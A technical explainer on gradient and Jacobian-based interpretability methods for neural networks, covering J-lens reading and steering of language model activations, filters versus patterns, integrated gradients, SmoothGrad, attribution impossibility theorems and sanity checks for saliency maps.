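The vector $v_k$ is the row of $W_UJ_\ell$ for token $k$. Like any gradient, it points in the direction where a push of a given length raises the token's logit most, to first order and on average. The model divides the final vector by a measure of its size before the unembedding, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) adds that the result holds only if the push leaves this divisor unchanged.

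Suppose two contexts are equally common and have the Jacobians

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{so}\qquad J_\ell=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

With the unembedding rows from before, the J-lens vector is $(1,1)$ for "tea" and $(-1,1)$ for "milk". A push along $(0.71,0.71)$ raises the logit of "tea" at a rate of 2.83 in the first context and 0 in the second. The average rate, 1.41, is the highest for any direction. But in the second context alone, the logit of "tea" rises fastest along $(0.71,-0.71)$, which is at right angles to the J-lens vector for "tea".

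J-lens vectors also have the common-offset problem. Adding the same vector $c$ to every row of $W_U$ leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds $J_\ell^\top c$ to every J-lens vector. The difference between two J-lens vectors stays the same. Murphy and Brostow remove the offset by subtracting the average J-lens vector before comparing models.

### Reading an activation and steering along a direction

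Gurnee and colleagues use J-lens vectors both to read activations and to change them. To read an activation, they skip the remaining layers and put $J_\ell$ in their place:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here "norm" is the model's usual final rescaling. Apart from this rescaling, each token's score is the dot product $\langle v_k,h_\ell\rangle$, and the highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words. In the example, the activation $(1,2)$ scores 3 for "tea" and 1 for "milk". An older method, the *logit lens*, applies $W_U$ directly to the activation. It would score 1 for "tea" and 2 for "milk", ranking "milk" first. The two methods agree closely in the last few layers, where little processing remains. In earlier layers the J-lens is easier to interpret than the logit lens, though its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third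 of the network.

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2-2$ silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the sentence, the J-lens list contained "nine" at one depth and "seven" at a later one, although neither word appeared in the text. In the last layers, the list switched to the next piece of the word the model was copying. Gurnee and colleagues report that the *tuned lens*, which uses a linear map trained to match the model's final prediction, tends to skip these intermediate steps.

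To steer a model, one adds a multiple of a vector to the activation:

$$h_\ell\leftarrow h_\ell+\alpha v_k .$$

Reading measures how far an activation already lies along a direction, and steering moves the activation along that direction to see what changes. A direction may work for one but not the other. For example, if a network keeps two copies of a fact and later layers use only one, the unused copy is enough to detect the fact perfectly, but changing that copy has no effect. The title of *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* refers to this kind of result, where detection succeeds and steering fails.

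This problem affects J-lens vectors less because they are computed from effects on the output, but those effects are averages. In the second context of the example, adding $(1,1)$ raises the J-lens score for "tea" by 2 without changing the output.

Murphy and Brostow show that, to first order, steering towards token $s$ changes the logit of another token $k$ in proportion to $\langle v_k,v_s\rangle/\|v_s\|$. The logits of tokens whose vectors point in similar directions therefore tend to rise together.

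A second difference between reading and steering is that rescaling the coordinates changes the steering direction but not the score. Suppose we double the first coordinate of the residual stream and adjust the later layers so that the model's outputs stay the same. The activation $(1,2)$ becomes $(2,2)$, and the vector for "tea" becomes $(0.5,1)$. The score is still 3. But steering along the new vector moves the activation along $(0.24,0.97)$ in the old coordinates, instead of $(0.71,0.71)$. The same dependence on units affects pixel gradients and latent codes.

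Murphy and Brostow's experiments suggest that the scaling of the coordinates matters less in practice than it might. They used 6,000 words to fit a rotation that maps one language model's J-lens vectors onto another's, and tested it on 300 other words. Steering with the rotated vectors was 92% as effective as steering with vectors from an unrestricted linear map. A rotation cannot correct for differences in the relative scales of the coordinates, so these scales seem to be similar in separately trained models. This doesn't prove that they are the right scales for an explanation.

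The rotation also worked between text and images. The researchers took the vector for "elephant" minus the vector for "dog" from Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model. They rotated it into Qwen3-VL-2B, which also accepts images, and added it to the activations for a photograph of a dog. The model's answer changed from "dog" to "elephant".

### Swapping one concept for another

In their main causal test of verbal reports, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it in one word. When the model was about to answer "Soccer", they swapped the amounts of "Soccer" and "Rugby" in its activations at every position.

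The exchange works as follows. For a source token $s$ and a target token $r$, they find the combination $c_sv_s+c_rv_r$ that best matches the activation, swap the two coefficients and leave the rest of the activation alone. The new activation is

$$h'=h+(c_s-c_r)(v_r-v_s).$$

The swap is a step along the difference between two J-lens vectors. To first order and on average, this direction most raises the target's logit relative to the source's. Any offset shared by all the vectors cancels in the subtraction. In the example, $(1,2)$ is 1.5 times the vector for "tea" plus 0.5 times the vector for "milk". Swapping the coefficients gives $(-1,2)$, which scores 1 for "tea" and 3 for "milk".

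After the swap, the model answered "Rugby". The researchers repeated this for 14 categories, choosing targets outside the model's ten most likely answers. With J-lens vectors, 88% of the targets reached the top five.

This leaves open whether other directions that represent the same concept would work equally well. To test this, the researchers recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this *concept vector* into a part made from 16 J-lens vectors with positive weights and a remainder. The first part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance. Yet when the researchers made both changes the same size, swapping along the first part brought the target into the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The 5% fell to zero when they also held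 the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values in every layer, so the remainder's small effect came through those coordinates.

Some of this success follows from the definition of J-lens vectors as the directions that promote words, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The failure of the remainder is more informative, because the remainder holds most of what distinguishes the concept in the activations. The test also scaled both parts to the same length. A part with 6 to 7% of the variance has only about a quarter of the vector's length, so the scaling enlarged it almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The figures therefore don't show how much each part contributes at its natural size.

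Another experiment suggests that the vectors do more than force a word into the output. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report anything it detected. They then added one J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", throughout the user's message. In most trials the model named the right concept at the point in its answer where the report belonged, and did not produce the word earlier.

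### What averaging keeps

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians in it. In four open models, the singular values of the average differed visibly from those of individual Jacobians. The researchers therefore worked out what kind of direction survives the averaging. For a unit push $v$, the strength of the averaged response is

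$$\|J_\ell v\|=\rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v).$$

The factor $\rho_c$ measures how well the responses agree across contexts, and $\rho_\tau$ measures how well they agree across later token positions. Both lie between 0 and 1. The quantity $a$ is the average size of the individual responses. In the example with two contexts, a push along $(0,1)$ changes the final vector by $(3,1)$ in one context and $(-1,1)$ in the other. These responses have an average length of 2.29, but the length of their average is 1.41, so $\rho_c=1.41/2.29=0.62$.

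The J-lens therefore favours directions whose effects are large, steady and similar in every context. This helps explain why it can show a topic that a model has been told to keep in mind throughout a passage. It is less suited to information that changes with every word, such as part of speech, or information whose effect depends on an earlier instruction. Ostrow and colleagues propose variants that pick out effects that alternate across positions at a chosen rate.

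Their analysis also makes the figure of 6 to 7% less surprising. None of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along a direction, so a direction the J-lens favours can account for almost any share of the variance.

They tested the theory on held-out text in the four open models. The leading J-lens directions had larger and more consistent effects than random ones. In the largest model, however, the directions in which activations vary most had effects as large as those of the J-lens directions after the fifth direction. The researchers also trained small transformers on sequences generated by hidden states that lasted for different lengths of time. The J-lens ranked these states in the order the theory predicted. The tests on language models used only one dataset and one layer per model. The analysis also concerns singular vectors of $J_\ell$, whereas Gurnee and colleagues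 work with sparse combinations of token vectors.

Gurnee and colleagues deliberately average the Jacobian across prompts. In their view, the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general readiness to say a word with the particular use of a concept in that prompt, and averaging isolates the general readiness. If so, averaging loses context-dependent effects but finds a direction that carries over to new prompts. A user who wants to explain one answer needs the Jacobian for that prompt instead.

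### Nearby tokens

The average covers all later positions, but most of its strength may come from a few pairs of positions. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the squared size of the Jacobian for every pair in Qwen3-8B and found that a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or its neighbours. Others involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones.

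They then rebuilt the lens from selected pairs. One test counted how many of the final layers correctly showed the next token, and the other counted how often a known intermediate concept appeared among the top ten words at any layer and position. The averages over six tasks were:

| Pairs of positions in the average | Layers showing the next token | Appearances of the concept |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
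| Strongest 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Strongest 1% | 0.98 | 16.45 |
| Each position with itself only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| All except each position with itself | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Effects at the same position were nearly enough to reproduce the original lens, so much of the J-lens's success comes from what the model is about to say next. The lens still found many of the concepts without the same-position pairs, so longer-range effects also carry information. Keeping the strongest 20% did best overall, though it slightly reduced the count on questions that require several steps of reasoning. The second test counts only appearances of the right concept, so it doesn't penalize a lens for showing more wrong ones.

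Gurnee and colleagues had tried several variants, including one that used only effects at the present position, and found that their qualitative results held. The dispute is therefore mainly about what a J-lens list represents. The shorter the range of the effects behind the list, the weaker the case for treating it as a list of things the model might say much later.

Yan and colleagues also offer a different interpretation of the average, as an approximation to the best linear prediction of the final vector. If the activations $h$ follow a Gaussian distribution and $f$ is the rest of the network, then

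$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]=\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1},$$

and the right-hand side is the slope from least-squares regression. Ostrow and colleagues reply that real activations are far from Gaussian, since a few of their values are enormous. The difference can be large. For $f(h)=h^3$ and a Gaussian $h$ with variance 1, the average slope and the regression slope are both 3. For a Laplace distribution with the same variance, which has heavier tails, the average slope is still 3 but the regression slope is 6.

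### Concepts without a word of their own

The J-lens has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, but many concepts need several tokens. It has no single vector for "conflict of interest", for example, so it may list only related words. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe extensions for longer words and phrases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also notes it, and adds that in later layers the lens tends to show little more than the model's output.

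A concept can be missing from the J-lens words while the model uses it, even if the concept has its own token. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in the past tense and asked it either to continue the passage or to say when the events took place. The word "past" appeared among the J-lens words for the passage only when the model was asked about the timing. The model still continued the passage in the past tense, so it was using that information even though "past" was not listed.

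## What the direction does not say

The J-lens list that omitted "past" was an accurate list of the words the activation promoted. It would mislead only someone who took it for a list of everything the model was using. Readers can likewise draw unsupported conclusions from any direction of greatest change, even when it is calculated correctly.

### Where a signal is and how to extract it

One tempting conclusion is that the direction shows where the relevant information lies in the data. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show why this is wrong with an example from brain recording. One electrode picks up a brain signal $s$ together with the heartbeat $d$, and another picks up only the heartbeat:

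$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d .$$

The model $f(x)=x_1-x_2$ recovers the brain signal perfectly, and its gradient is $(1,-1)$. When the brain signal rises by one unit, the recordings change by $(1,0)$, so only the first electrode picks it up. The second electrode has a weight only because subtracting its reading removes the heartbeat. The two gradient entries are equal in size, but this doesn't mean that both electrodes pick up the brain signal equally strongly.

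*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) analyses the same case. The weights $w$ have to respond to the signal, which moves the data along $(1,0)$, and ignore the heartbeat, which moves them along $(1,1)$:

$$\langle w,(1,0)\rangle=1,\qquad\langle w,(1,1)\rangle=0 .$$

Only $w=(1,-1)$ meets both conditions. If the second electrode picked up the heartbeat half as strongly, the heartbeat would move the data along $(1,0.5)$ and the weights would have to be $(1,-2)$. The electrode with no brain signal would then have the weight that is larger in magnitude, although the brain signal had not changed.

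Haufe and colleagues distinguish a *filter*, the weights that extract a signal from the data, from a *pattern*, the change that the signal makes to the data. They warn that a surgeon who mistook a filter for a pattern could cut in the wrong place. The gradient of a linear model is its filter.

Statisticians call an input like the second electrode a *suppressor variable*, meaning one that is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in other inputs. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the importance scores that several explanation methods give such a variable and finds that many are not zero. Keeping only the top-ranked features generally doesn't exclude suppressors, since they can rank high.

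One can compute the pattern from the filter and the covariance matrix of the data. Let $\hat s=w^\top x$ be the model's output, and suppose all variables have mean zero. The goal is a vector $a$ such that $x=a\hat s+\varepsilon$, where the remainder $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with $\hat s$. Multiplying both sides by $\hat s$ and averaging removes the remainder and leaves $\mathbb{E}[x\hat s]=a\,\mathbb{E}[\hat s^2]$. Since $\mathbb{E}[x\hat s]=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]w=\Sigma w$, the pattern is

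$$a=\frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top\Sigma w}.$$

If the brain signal has variance 1 and the independent heartbeat has variance 4, then

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

and the denominator is 1, so the pattern is $(1,0)$, as it should be. If the heart beat faster whenever the brain signal rose, the second entry would no longer be zero. The pattern shows which inputs vary with the output, whatever the reason.

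Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which the signal made up only 10% of the data. The classifiers' filters correlated with the true pattern at 0.44 to 0.76, depending on the type of classifier, while the patterns computed from those filters correlated with it at 0.96 to 0.99. They also analysed real recordings from 59 electrodes on a person resting with closed eyes. A single electrical source in the brain could account almost perfectly for each of five patterns, but only poorly for the corresponding filters.

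The vector $\Sigma w$ appeared earlier as the best step under the covariance-weighted norm and as the direction a linear decoder produces. Measuring steps by how the data vary therefore turns a linear model's filter into its pattern. This helps explain why decoded latent directions look more like the signal than pixel gradients do.

### Patterns in nonlinear networks

For a nonlinear network, Haufe and colleagues expect an exact formula for the pattern only in very special cases. Linear regression of the inputs on the output still gives the coefficients $\mathrm{Cov}[x,f(x)]/\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]$. If the inputs are Gaussian, the covariance equals $\Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x)]$ by the regression identity from the previous section, so multiplying the mean gradient by $\Sigma$ gives the pattern, up to scale.

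The regression can fail completely, for example when the model computes $(x_1-x_2)^2=s^2$ and the brain signal $s$ is symmetric around zero. The covariance between each input and the output is then zero, and so is the estimated pattern. Multiplying a single gradient by $\Sigma$ still gives the right direction in this example. At $s=1$ the gradient is $(2,-2)$ and the product is $(2,0)$, which is correct because the signal moves the data along the same line everywhere. Photographs have no such line, because a smile changes different pixels in each one. Correcting one gradient is therefore reliable only if the network is nearly linear over the data used to compute the covariance and those data all change in the same way with the signal.

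*Learning how to explain neural networks* applies the correction neuron by neuron. For each ReLU neuron, it fits one pattern to the inputs that switch the neuron on and another to those that leave it off, then uses patterns in place of weights in the backward pass. To compare methods, it subtracts each method's estimate of the signal from a layer's input and checks how well a linear readout can predict the neuron's output from what remains. On this test, the gradient did little better than a random direction in the higher layers of VGG16. The pattern method is exact for linear models, but in deep networks it relies on fitting each neuron separately.

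The same distinction applies to concepts in a network's activations, where *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) calls the pattern an encoding direction and the filter a decoding direction. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the two are the same only if the activations vary equally in all directions. The same paper identifies a concept's pattern as the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. In a simulated example from *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), stretching the signal's axis by a factor of 1,000 reduced the signal's weight in the filter and turned the filter away from the concept's true direction. Gurnee and colleagues' concept vector is such a difference of averages, while J-lens vectors are averaged gradients, so there is no reason to expect much overlap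 between them.

Haufe and colleagues show that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each input and the target. We can compute this covariance without a model, so we learn little from the pattern about how the model works. If the second electrode came loose and read zero, the model's estimate would be wrong by the whole heartbeat. We can see this from the gradient $(1,-1)$, but not from the pattern $(1,0)$.

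### Inputs with no slope

A second mistake is to treat an input as unimportant because its slope is small. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the one-neuron network

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the slope is zero. But the output is 1 only because the input is 2 and not 0, so it would be absurd to conclude that the input had nothing to do with it. Networks often *saturate* in this way when they already have ample evidence for a class.

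*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up the slopes on the way to the input instead of using only the last one. It needs a *baseline* $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of evidence, such as a black image. The score of input $i$ is

$$(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

With a baseline of 0, the path in the example runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the score is $2\times\tfrac12=1$, which equals the whole rise in the output. In general, the scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called *completeness*. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations along the path are enough to approximate the scores.

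The score of 1 is an attribution, so it does not show how changing the current input would affect the output. At $x=2$, raising the input has no effect, and neither does lowering it by up to 1. The zero slope correctly describes how the output responds to small changes.

The score also depends on the baseline. If the path starts at 1.5 instead of 0, the score is zero because the function is flat along the whole path. If the baseline is a black image, a black ball on a white background receives no credit because its pixels do not differ from the baseline.

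Even with an agreed baseline, different methods can reasonably divide the output among the inputs in different ways. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1,x_2)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as the inputs go from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller input. Another complete method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, gives each input half. The researchers call the choice between these results somewhat subjective. The gradient at $(1,3)$, which is $(1,0)$, involves no such choice, but it describes only how the output responds to small changes from that point.

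### Slopes that do not last

A slope can also mislead when someone applies it to a large change. For a smooth function, curvature determines how soon this happens. If the slope along any line changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, then a step of length $\delta$ in the direction of greatest increase satisfies

$$f(x_0+\delta v^*)-f(x_0)\ge\delta\,\|\nabla f(x_0)\|-\tfrac12M\delta^2 .$$

The output is certain to rise for steps shorter than $2\|\nabla f(x_0)\|/M$. With a gradient of length 5 and $M=10$, this limit is 1. A longer step may lower the output.

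In a ReLU network, the slope jumps where two linear pieces meet, so no finite $M$ works there. The pieces can also be tiny. Suppose a network's output is $x$ plus a fine zigzag with a height of 0.009, whose slope alternates between $9$ and $-9$ every 0.001 units. The total slope is 10 at half the points and $-8$ at the other half. A step of 0.5 always raises the output by about 0.5, so the gradient has the wrong sign for that step at half the points, and its magnitude is far too large everywhere.

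Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, found that deep networks begin training with slopes that vary erratically from one input to the next. They built untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons per layer, and computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced points. Neighbouring points had similar slopes when the network had a single hidden layer, but with 24 layers the slopes looked like white noise.

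"The Shattered Gradients Problem" (Balduzzi et al., 2017) proves that in a plain ReLU network the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is $1/2^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers between a neuron and the output. A typical input activates half of the neurons in each layer, but only a quarter are active for both inputs, so each layer halves the share of active paths that the two inputs have in common. After ten layers the correlation is about 0.001. *Skip connections*, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decline to $(3/4)^L$, or 0.056 after ten layers. The usual rescaling of activations slows it further.

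These results apply before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. But there is evidence that some of it remains. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gave a trained classifier a photograph and gradually added noise too faint to see. The classifier's answer stayed correct throughout, but the slopes for a single pixel changed sharply. They suggested that such meaningless local variation causes much of the speckle in saliency maps.

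Their method, also called SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat g(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches the gradient of a blurred network, whose output at $x$ is the average of $f$ over noisy copies of $x$. SmoothGrad therefore approximates the direction that most raises the average output when every copy takes the same small step. In the zigzag example, noise much wider than the zigzag gives a slope of about 1, which is right for the longer step. For the saturated network at $x=2$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a slope of about 0.02, because about 2% of the copies fall below 1, where the function still rises.

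Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies. They compared the maps by eye on a random sample of 200 images and found them consistently more coherent than those from ordinary or integrated gradients. They call their explanation of why the method works a conjecture.

A method can make a map clearer by removing real information about the network. The noise that SmoothGrad averages over is at least 15 times as large as the ostrich perturbations that fooled AlexNet, so averaging may remove the sensitivity that such attacks exploit. *AdaptGrad* (2024) notes that the noise also pushes some pixels outside the valid range. For example, about half the noisy copies of a black pixel are darker than black, so the average includes slopes at images that cannot exist.

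### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular explanation methods may be no better than guessing for predicting a model's behaviour near an input. The theorems cover methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the method gives each feature the score it would have on its own. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, and so does *SHAP*, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

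The idea behind the proof is visible with one input. Completeness then forces the score to equal $f(x)-f(x')$, whatever happens in between. With a baseline of 0, these three functions all receive a score of 1 at $x=2$:

| Function | Slope at $x=2$ |
|---|---|
| $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ | 0 |
| $x/2$ | 0.5 |
| $x$ up to 1.5, then $3-x$ | −1 |

A positive score therefore does not show whether raising the input would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Functions that behave the same near an input can also have different scores. The constant function 1 behaves like the saturated network around $x=2$, but its score is 0, while the network's is 1.

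The general theorem concerns a user who has to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as whether its output rises or falls with a feature. *Specificity* is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. For any rule based only on a complete and linear score,

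$$\text{specificity}\le1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss already reaches the theorem's bound. The theorem assumes that the possible models include ones that behave either way near the input and follow almost any piecewise-linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can perfectly distinguish models that respond to a sufficiently small change in a feature from models that do not. How small the change must be depends on the model, because a function can be flat at a point and rise steeply just beyond it. A guarantee for many models therefore needs a limit on how quickly their slopes can change.

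The experiments were less favorable to gradients. The researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether each explanation method predicted the network's response. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients sometimes did much better than guessing on the five tabular datasets, but on the three image datasets every method was close to guessing. Each feature in the image datasets was a single pixel, so the result shows that a pixel's slope is a poor guide to that pixel's effect over a moderate range. The experiments did not test a step that changes all the pixels together.

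*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a theorem that applies to gradients. Suppose two inputs are always equal in the data. The scores $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ then make the same predictions, but their gradients, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, rank the inputs in opposite orders. No ranking can match each model, stay the same across equally good models and also place one input above the other in every pair. A gradient correctly describes one trained network, but retraining could reverse its ranking of the inputs, so the ranking is poor evidence about which input matters in the world.

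### Whether a slope explains

Whether the direction of greatest change explains an output depends on what counts as an explanation. On one view, to explain an outcome is to say what would have made a difference to it. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly treat the purpose of an explanation as predicting what a model would do if its input changed. By this standard, a gradient is a good explanation, because it predicts the effect of every sufficiently small change, including changes to several features at once, and anyone can check the predictions by running the model. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the gradient is also the same for any two networks that compute the same function, so it does not depend on implementation details.

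The opposing view is that a gradient only describes how the network responds near a point. The best argument for this is the saturated network, whose output is 1 because its input is large, which its slope doesn't show. The change that makes a difference to an output need not be small, and here the input has to drop by more than 1 before the output changes.

The gradient is also only one of many directions that change the output. A step at 60 degrees to the gradient still changes the output half as fast as a step along it. For a photograph with 150,528 values, one can choose 150,527 such steps, with an angle of about 76 degrees between any two of them. Each is a correct answer to what would change the output, and most look nothing like the others. The gradient is the steepest direction only under a particular way of measuring distance, and the steepest direction is not necessarily the one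 a person needs to know about.

The direction of greatest output change can still reasonably be called an explanation when the question is about small changes. The gradient can explain why two nearly identical inputs received different scores, provided it stays nearly constant between them. Explaining why a network called a photograph a car usually requires something else, either an attribution with a stated baseline or an account of the network's internal steps.

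The explanation must also make clear whether it concerns the model or the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a counterfactual explanation may recommend changing a suppressor variable, which can have no effect on the real outcome. Suppose a model estimates fever by subtracting a room thermometer's reading from a skin sensor's, because the room also warms the skin sensor. Putting ice on the room thermometer would raise the estimate, and the gradient correctly explains why, but the patient's fever would not change.

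## Testing a direction before relying on it

A direction of greatest change implies predictions about the output, which a user can test before relying on the direction. Some tests take only a few runs of the network, while others need new training or human participants. It makes sense to start with the tests that take a few runs, because a direction that fails them isn't worth further work.

### Predicted and actual change

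Take steps of several sizes along the direction and compare the output's actual change with the change that the slope predicts. For the small two-input network at $(1,2)$, where the first logit's gradient is $(3,4)$, steps directly against the gradient give:

| Length of step | Predicted change | Actual change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −5 | −4.8 | 0.96 |
| 2 | −10 | −7.6 | 0.76 |
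| 4 | −20 | −8 | 0.40 |

At the smallest steps, the ratio should be close to 1. If it isn't, the most likely cause is a mistake, such as differentiating one output and measuring another, or forgetting that the program rescales its inputs. At longer steps the ratio usually drifts away from 1, and the user must decide how much drift is acceptable. A ratio of 0.76 still gives a fair idea of the effect. A negative ratio means that the output moves opposite to the predicted direction, which can happen in a network whose output zigzags over short distances.

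The length of the longest step should depend on the question. If the question is why two patients received different scores, for example, the longest step should be as long as the distance between their inputs.

The same check works in a latent space. Cohen and colleagues moved the codes of chest X-rays along latent gradients and plotted the predictions of three classifiers for four conditions. They took smooth curves as a sign of a good representation. A curve that rises and then falls would be a warning that the images no longer show steadily more of what the classifier responds to.

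### Control directions

For a small enough step, the gradient increases the output more than any other direction of the same length, so comparing it with random directions is uninformative. The comparison is useful only when a random direction could do better, which is possible with longer steps, with a direction averaged over many inputs and tested on new ones, and with a smoothed or decoded direction.

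The controls should also vary as real data do. Suppose an activation has 1,000 coordinates, ten of them hold nearly all the variance, and the gradient has equal entries in these ten and zeros elsewhere. Random directions with the covariance of real activations then have a typical slope of 32% of the maximum, so a proposed direction with a slope of 30% is unremarkable. Purely random directions have a typical slope of only 3%, so using them as controls would make the same direction look ten times better than chance. A poor choice of control made GPT-2 seem especially sensitive to differences between real activations.

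Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues tested whether the leading axis of their neutrino network's direction head was simply a direction in which activations vary a lot. The axis had cosines of 0.62 and 0.52 with the two directions of greatest variance, and they concluded that it was related to these directions but distinct. The cosines imply that about two thirds of the axis's squared length lies in the plane of the two directions, so random directions that ignore the variance would be far too weak a baseline.

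Controls also helped identify which features the network's output heads rely on. Removing a feature that marks bright, clean events raised the direction head's error by 0.034 degrees. Removing unrelated features that were active equally often raised it by 0.024 degrees, so the feature hardly mattered to that head. For the head that predicts the size of the error, removing the same feature multiplied one plus the predicted error in degrees by about 1.36, far more than removing the controls did. Each test used 20 controls. A feature no different from its controls would still have a larger effect than all 20 about once in 21 tries, so fewer controls would make the test too weak.

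### Nearby inputs, new seeds and new data

Recomputing the direction after adding faint noise to the input shows how local the direction is. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8 brightness levels in 512 correctly classified photographs. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards, whether they used gradients, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, a method that compares activations with those for a reference input.

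For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, two unrelated maps would share about 2% of these pixels, so some agreement remained. The random noise also left the overall shape of the maps mostly intact. Even with this much change, the maps can therefore support a claim that a network responds to the region around a bird's head, but not a claim about particular pixels.

Many explanation methods use randomness, such as noisy copies of the input, random starting vectors or a random sample of prompts. Rerunning the method with a new seed should barely change the direction it finds. Retraining the network with a new seed is a separate test, which checks whether the direction is specific to one network or also appears in others trained on the same task.

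Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues show why one run of a method isn't enough. They trained four sparse autoencoders on the same activations. A version of the feature for bright, clean events appeared in all four and met every validation criterion in three. A feature for events full of possibly noisy signals met the criteria only in the first. With a single run, the features would have looked about equally well established.

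They also split a million events into five separate sets, so that they could test each feature on different events from the ones they used to find it. The same precaution applies to an averaged direction, though finding the same direction in new data doesn't make it typical.

*Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) warns that explanations under two distance metrics may not be interchangeable, even when the models predict about equally well. This is a reason to find the direction once more with a different metric. If the direction changes a great deal, the user should report which metric they used and why.

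### Randomising the weights

A picture can look like a good explanation without depending on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and recomputed the explanation after each layer. They also randomised one layer at a time while keeping the trained weights in the others. An explanation that hardly changes can't be describing the learned weights.

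They ran the test on three kinds of network, including Inception v3, which classifies photographs. They compared the maps with several measures of similarity, including the correlation between the maps' pixel rankings, both with and without the signs of the scores.

| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changes |
| Input times gradient, integrated gradients | The signs become unrelated, but the outline of the object remains |
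| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changes |

Guided backpropagation alters the gradient by setting negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. The result resembles the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

Input times gradient keeps the outline for a different reason. In an image of a digit on a black background, the black pixels are zero, so their products are zero whatever the weights are. Even a random network produces a map in the shape of the digit. The correlation between absolute values stays high, while the correlation with signs falls to zero almost as soon as the top layers are random. The signs are essential to a direction of greatest change, so a user should compare them too.

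A second test randomises the training labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the training set, then compared the explanations for these networks with those for networks trained on the true labels. Gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of each digit.

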